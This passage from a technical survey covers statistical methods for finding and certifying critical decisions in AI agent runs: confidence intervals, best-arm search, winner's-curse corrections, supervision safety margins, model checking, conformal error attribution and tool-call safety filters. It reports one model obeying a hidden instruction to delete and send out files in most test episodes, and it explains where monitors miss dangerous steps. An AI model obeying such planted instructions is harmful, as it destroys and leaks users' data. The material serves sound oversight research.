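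Other intervals use the variance, so they are narrower when results vary little. If all 877 rollouts with a backup succeed, an exact binomial interval puts the failure rate below 0.5%, compared with 5% for Hoeffding's. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops intervals that adapt to the variance in this way for any results with a known range.

### Stopping early

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of rollouts is chosen in advance. An analyst who keeps checking the results in order to stop as soon as the answer is clear has more chances to be misled. Grushin and colleagues recalculate their interval after each trial and stop when it is narrow enough, so its actual coverage can fall below 95% even if the losses are normally distributed.

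The remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this for every possible sample size, with shares that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within the limit. This allows stopping at any time but can require many more rollouts. If look n receives the share δ/(n(n + 1)), narrowing both intervals to ±0.05 takes about 4,200 rollouts per action instead of 877. With only five planned looks and equal shares, it takes 1,199.

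Many comparisons can stop much sooner. Suppose an analyst wants to know which script is better without a backup and checks the results after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,199 rollouts of each. At the first check, each interval is ±0.17. The true success rates are 0.9 and 0.5, so about 80% of the time the intervals no longer overlap, and by the second check they almost never do. The choice of text editor makes no difference, so the analyst will usually run all 1,199 rollouts of each option.

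### Finding the most important steps

Finding the most important step in a run resembles best-arm identification, a statistical problem in which a player tries several slot machines ("arms") to find the one with the highest average payout. Each step corresponds to a machine, and each try corresponds to a pair of rollouts, one for each action.

Elimination methods drop a step once its interval lies below the leader's. Suppose one step out of 100 has an effect of 0.4, the others have none, and the analyst plans five looks at the data. After 250 pairs per step, the intervals are ±0.20, and about half of the unimportant steps drop out. After 500 pairs, the intervals are ±0.14, and the rest usually drop out. The search takes about 75,000 rollouts, compared with 166,000 for an interval of ±0.10 at every step.

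The savings are much smaller when many steps are nearly tied. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) proves that in the worst case, any elimination method needs about

n ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

tries to find one of n candidates that is within ε of the best. Differences between success rates run from −1 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.10 on that scale corresponds to ε = 0.05. With 100 steps and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 rollouts.

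Better allocation of samples helps when the gaps are unequal. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) allocates samples so that every possible wrong answer becomes equally unlikely, and the number of samples required approaches the theoretical minimum as δ approaches zero. But the analyst doesn't know the gaps beforehand, and learning them takes additional samples. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) separates the number of samples needed to learn the gaps from the number needed to tell the candidates apart.

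To list all the critical steps, an analyst can keep every step whose interval reaches the threshold. If every interval contains its step's true effect, no critical step is missing, but some of the listed steps may be unimportant. With a threshold of 0.2 and intervals of ±0.10, a step with a true effect barely above zero could be included.

*Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020) presents a method for listing the good candidates. With probability 1 − δ, the list contains every candidate within ε of the best and none more than ε + γ below it. To save rollouts, the method samples mostly the current leader, which sets the threshold, and the candidates just above and below that threshold. A smaller γ makes the list more exact but takes more rollouts.

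### The top step looks better than it is

Suppose none of the 100 steps matters. Every action leads to success half the time, and an analyst runs each action 100 times. The estimated differences between actions have a standard error of 0.07, and the largest of the 100 estimates is about 0.18 on average, the same as the true effect of the backup decision. An estimate of that size would have an ordinary 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.32. In 92% of such analyses, the interval for the step with the largest estimate would lie entirely above zero.

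The step with the highest estimate is often one that was lucky in the sample, an effect called the winner's curse, so an interval that ignores the selection is centered too high. Du and colleagues ran into this problem when few of the steps that stood out in one half of their rollouts also stood out in the other half.

One correction widens all the intervals enough that they hold simultaneously. For 100 steps, each interval extends about 3.5 standard errors on each side instead of 2, so the interval in the example becomes 0.18 ± 0.25, which includes zero. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compares this approach with intervals that condition on which candidate won, and with a hybrid that uses the conditional interval when the winner is clear and the simultaneous interval otherwise.

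*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias and also works for the top k candidates. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the selection, which gives shorter intervals than earlier methods while choosing nearly the same candidates.

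Someone who can replay the agent can more simply choose the step with one batch of rollouts and measure it with a fresh batch. The ordinary interval is then valid for the chosen step, though that step may not be the most important one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the chosen option from the loss caused by choosing the wrong one, and fresh rollouts fix only the overestimation.

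### Safety margins

To help people supervise an agent as it acts, Grushin and colleagues run rollouts in advance to calibrate a proxy that takes almost no time to compute. The proxy is the agent's highest action value minus its lowest or, for the agents that output action probabilities, the same difference in log-probabilities.

1. At one moment in each of 1,000 games, record the proxy and measure true criticality, the expected loss from n random actions, for six values of n from 1 to 32.
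2. For each n, estimate the 95th percentile of the measured loss at every value of the proxy.
3. During a new game, look up the percentiles for the current proxy value. The safety margin is the largest tested n for which the percentile is within a chosen tolerance, provided that it is also within the tolerance for every smaller n tested.

Suppose the percentiles at some proxy value are 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two, 0.45 for four and 0.9 for eight. With a tolerance of 0.5, the safety margin is four actions.

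High proxy values are rare, so Grushin and colleagues chose half of the moments at random and spread the other half evenly over the proxy's range. A poor proxy makes the margins less useful but not invalid. If low proxy values sometimes accompany large losses, the 95th percentile of loss at those values rises and the margin shrinks, so safe moments look more dangerous than they are.

The percentiles were checked by estimating them again from 760 moments and testing them on 200 others. Across four agents and six values of n, the loss stayed within the estimated percentile in 93% to 100% of test moments, compared with a target of 95%. With 200 test moments, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the few shortfalls could be due to chance.

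This is good evidence that the method works on average over the moments tested, but a supervisor cares most about the dangerous ones. Average coverage of 95% could mean 99% in nine-tenths of moments and 59% in the remaining tenth. Only about 35 to 51 moments effectively contribute to the estimate at any one proxy value. Grushin and colleagues calculate that the true coverage there could be 8 to 10 percentage points too low, though they call this estimate very rough. The calibration is weakest where the proxy indicates the most danger, because the data there were so sparse that they left out the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values when estimating the percentiles.

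A margin of four limits only the expected loss from four random actions, so four particular mistakes can still be unsafe. In Pong, an expected loss of half a point can mean an even chance of losing a point. The margins can also miss larger losses between the tested values of n, as with the Pong agent that sometimes did worse after 16 random actions than after 32.

In Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues examined the moment just before the agent's ship was destroyed, across 100 games. Of these moments, 47% for one agent and 22% for the other were among the 5% that the proxy rated most critical. Picking moments at random would give 5%, so the proxy is informative for both agents, but a supervisor who watched only the top 5% would miss more than half of the losses.

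With a tolerance of one point of discounted reward, the first agent's margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole games and 2.5 just before a loss. The second agent's margin averaged 4.7 and 2.0. A warning one step before the ship is destroyed may come too late to help, and Grushin and colleagues did not test whether a human could have prevented the losses.

Each table of margins applies to only one trained agent. Further training changes both the proxy and the losses, so it requires collecting the data again.

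### Certainty from a complete model

An analyst with a complete model of the environment can replace sampling with calculation. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent stays safe with at least a required probability. The method requires knowing every state, action and transition probability, and the agent must always take the same action in the same state.

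At first, the analyst knows nothing about the agent's choices. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a model, calculates two bounds for each state. The optimistic bound assumes that the agent makes the safest choice everywhere, and the pessimistic bound assumes that it makes the most dangerous one. The importance of a state is

rank(s) = max [e(s, a) − e(s, a′)],

where e(s, a) is the optimistic bound after action a, and the maximum is over all pairs of actions. This is the spread of action values with the safest possible continuation.

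The analyst then looks up what the agent does in the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions there from the model, and recalculates. Each round brings the bounds closer together. The agent is certain to meet the requirement from a given state if the pessimistic bound there reaches the required probability, and certain to miss it if the optimistic bound falls below that probability.

Suppose an agent in the database task always makes a backup, but would run script Y if it hadn't made one. It must have a 95% chance of success, and at the start the bounds on that chance are 0.5 and 1. The script choice without a backup has a rank of 0.4 and the backup choice has a rank of 0.1, so the analyst looks up the script first. The answer is Y, which means that skipping the backup can lead to success only half the time, and the rank of the backup choice rises to 0.5. Looking up that choice raises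 the lower bound at the start to 1, which proves that the agent is safe without the analyst having to find out which editor it uses.

Pranger and colleagues tried this on a small grid with lava, surrounded by slippery tiles. Looking up the agent's action in 33 of the 196 states was enough to classify them all, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they chose the states at random, with the same bounds, they had to look up nearly all of them.

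In a drone simulation with 25,517 states, the method tested five controllers, each designed for a different level of wind. It proved that three were safe in every state where safety was possible. The other two behaved unsafely in 15 and 775 states where a safe choice existed. Ordinary random testing also found failures, but it couldn't show that the remaining states were safe.

Finding every important decision took too long in a skiing game with about 2.2 million states. Grouping similar states and testing a fifth of each group cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the result was no longer certain, because an untested state in a group may be unsafe. Even without grouping, the proof applies only to the model. If the real slippery tiles are more slippery than the modeled ones, a state proved safe in the model may be unsafe in reality.

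### Moving to language-model agents

Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged to language-model agents, regardless of how long a run is or what form the actions take, as long as the results are independent and lie in a known range. The weak point is whether the rollouts measure the decision they are meant to measure.

States can be repeated exactly in written reasoning and self-contained tools, but often not in live services. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for errors from restoring a state imperfectly, so the analyst has to widen the confidence interval to include them.

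**A fixed policy** means the same model, instructions and tools throughout. A developer can freeze all three, but a customer using a hosted model may not notice when it is updated. Even without an update, a supervisor who starts intervening at flagged steps changes what happens after those steps, so importance measured without supervision may no longer apply.

**Known alternatives** are the hardest to obtain. A language model can write practically anything, unlike a Pong player with a handful of moves, so no set of confidence intervals can cover every possible action. Choosing actions uniformly at random doesn't solve this, because random tokens seldom form a valid command. An analyst can still guarantee bounds on the average effect of alternatives drawn by a stated rule, such as resampling from the agent's own policy, but the sample may miss rare disasters. If none of 877 resampled actions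 deletes the database, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.34% of such actions would.

When a method learns its threshold in advance, it matters how closely the calibration tasks resemble deployment. Grushin and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same game. An agent calibrated on repairing small programs may meet different kinds of critical steps in a large one, and one can't tell this from the calibration data alone.

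### Sets that contain the decisive error

Conformal prediction turns almost any score into a set with guaranteed coverage. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find a stretch of a failed run that contains the decisive error.

One approach starts with failed runs in which the error is already labeled. One version has a language model rate how suspicious each step is, then adds up the ratings from the start of the run through the labeled error and divides by the run's length to get one score per run. For a new run, it returns the longest opening stretch whose score stays within a threshold.

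The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. If the new run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1. The probability that the stretch includes the error is therefore k/(n + 1). With 92 calibration runs and a target of 80%, k is 75 and the coverage is 75/93, or 80.6%. This holds even if the suspicion ratings are uninformative, though the stretch will then be long.

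On Who&When, the stretches were long. At 80% coverage, the best method removed only about 31% of the steps, so a developer would still have to read about 35 steps of a 50-step run.

Much of that reduction probably comes from where the errors occur. Decisive errors in Who&When tend to occur early, which favors a method that keeps the start of the run. In one set of mathematics runs with mostly early errors, the same method removed 64% of the steps with a judge barely better than chance and 65% with a much better judge. The best judge did help a method that can return scattered steps, which removed 78% of the steps with that judge.

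The guarantee is an average over runs, so it doesn't give an 80% probability for the particular run a developer is looking at. Coverage could be 95% for the 126 short runs in Who&When and only 47% for the other 58, and still average 80%. The guarantee also assumes that each run has a single decisive error, and it applies to the step the experts labeled. If they blamed the wrong step, the set is designed to contain that step instead of the true error.

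Feng and colleagues also used the sets to decide how far to rewind a failed run before letting the agents try again. Across three collections of mathematics problems, 68% to 77% of these retries succeeded, compared with 67% to 76% when the agents restarted from the single most suspicious step. These differences are within the uncertainty of the experiment.

### Certificates for risk

Other work from 2026 certifies what an agent as a whole might do. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, bound the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task. They place a filter between the agent and its tools:

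1. An engineer replaces the agent's long history with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has write access and whether someone has confirmed the change.
2. Logs show how each type of tool call changes these facts. Confidence bounds allow for limited data, and a call that the logs don't cover counts as maximally uncertain.
3. A program calculates the highest possible risk, assuming that the agent always makes the worst permitted call and that the transition probabilities are the worst ones consistent with the logs.
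4. If the risk exceeds a chosen budget, the program forbids further calls until it doesn't. The agent can always stop and hand over to a person.

The calculation assumes the worst agent, so it doesn't need a fixed policy, and the certificate remains valid when a developer swaps in another model. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei ran seven agents with the same filter for 150 episodes each, and none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. Without the filter, the rate of harmful episodes ranged from zero to 84.7%. One model followed a hidden instruction to delete and send out files in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained it. The filter blocked the deletion every time without lowering the model's success rate.

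The certificate assumes that the chosen facts include everything about the past that affects what a call does next. Logs can show that a fact is missing, as they did when Baheri and Wei removed the one about confirmation, but they can't show that the list is complete. If history left out of these facts shifts each step's probabilities by a total of 0.01, the risk over ten steps could rise by up to 0.05, the whole risk budget in the file-system test.

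*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with several milestones. Evaluators start an agent from a prepared state before each milestone. In one example, there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning of the task, evaluators can certify with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

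This certificate assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. It isn't enough for this to hold on average. Suppose one deployment in ten gives the agent a permission that makes two milestones trivial, and both are impossible without it. Separate tests would show a 10% success rate at each milestone, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both, but the agent would pass both in 10% of deployments. The same mistake is possible whenever an analyst tests steps separately and combines the results.

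*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to individual steps. It argues that a few bottlenecks determine whether many long tasks succeed, and it certifies how accurately an agent's choices reflect the probability of one particular transition. The result requires a finite set of states and an agent that doesn't choose at random, and the procedure takes the true probability as an input. It doesn't measure how much the agent's choice at that step affects the outcome.

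None of these certificates bounds the importance of a single decision in a language-model agent's run, and no published method appears to do so for long tasks with live tools. An approximate version for tasks whose state can be restored could combine safety margins with conformal prediction. An analyst would take one random step from each of 200 runs, measure its importance with 100 rollouts of each of two actions, and use the results to calibrate an upper limit on importance from a proxy that needs little compute. The calibration would take 40,000 rollouts. If the new runs resembled the old ones, the limit would hold for 95% of new steps on average. It would apply to importance as measured with 100 rollouts, which includes noise. The limit could also fail mostly at the critical steps, since they are rare enough to fit within the other 5%.
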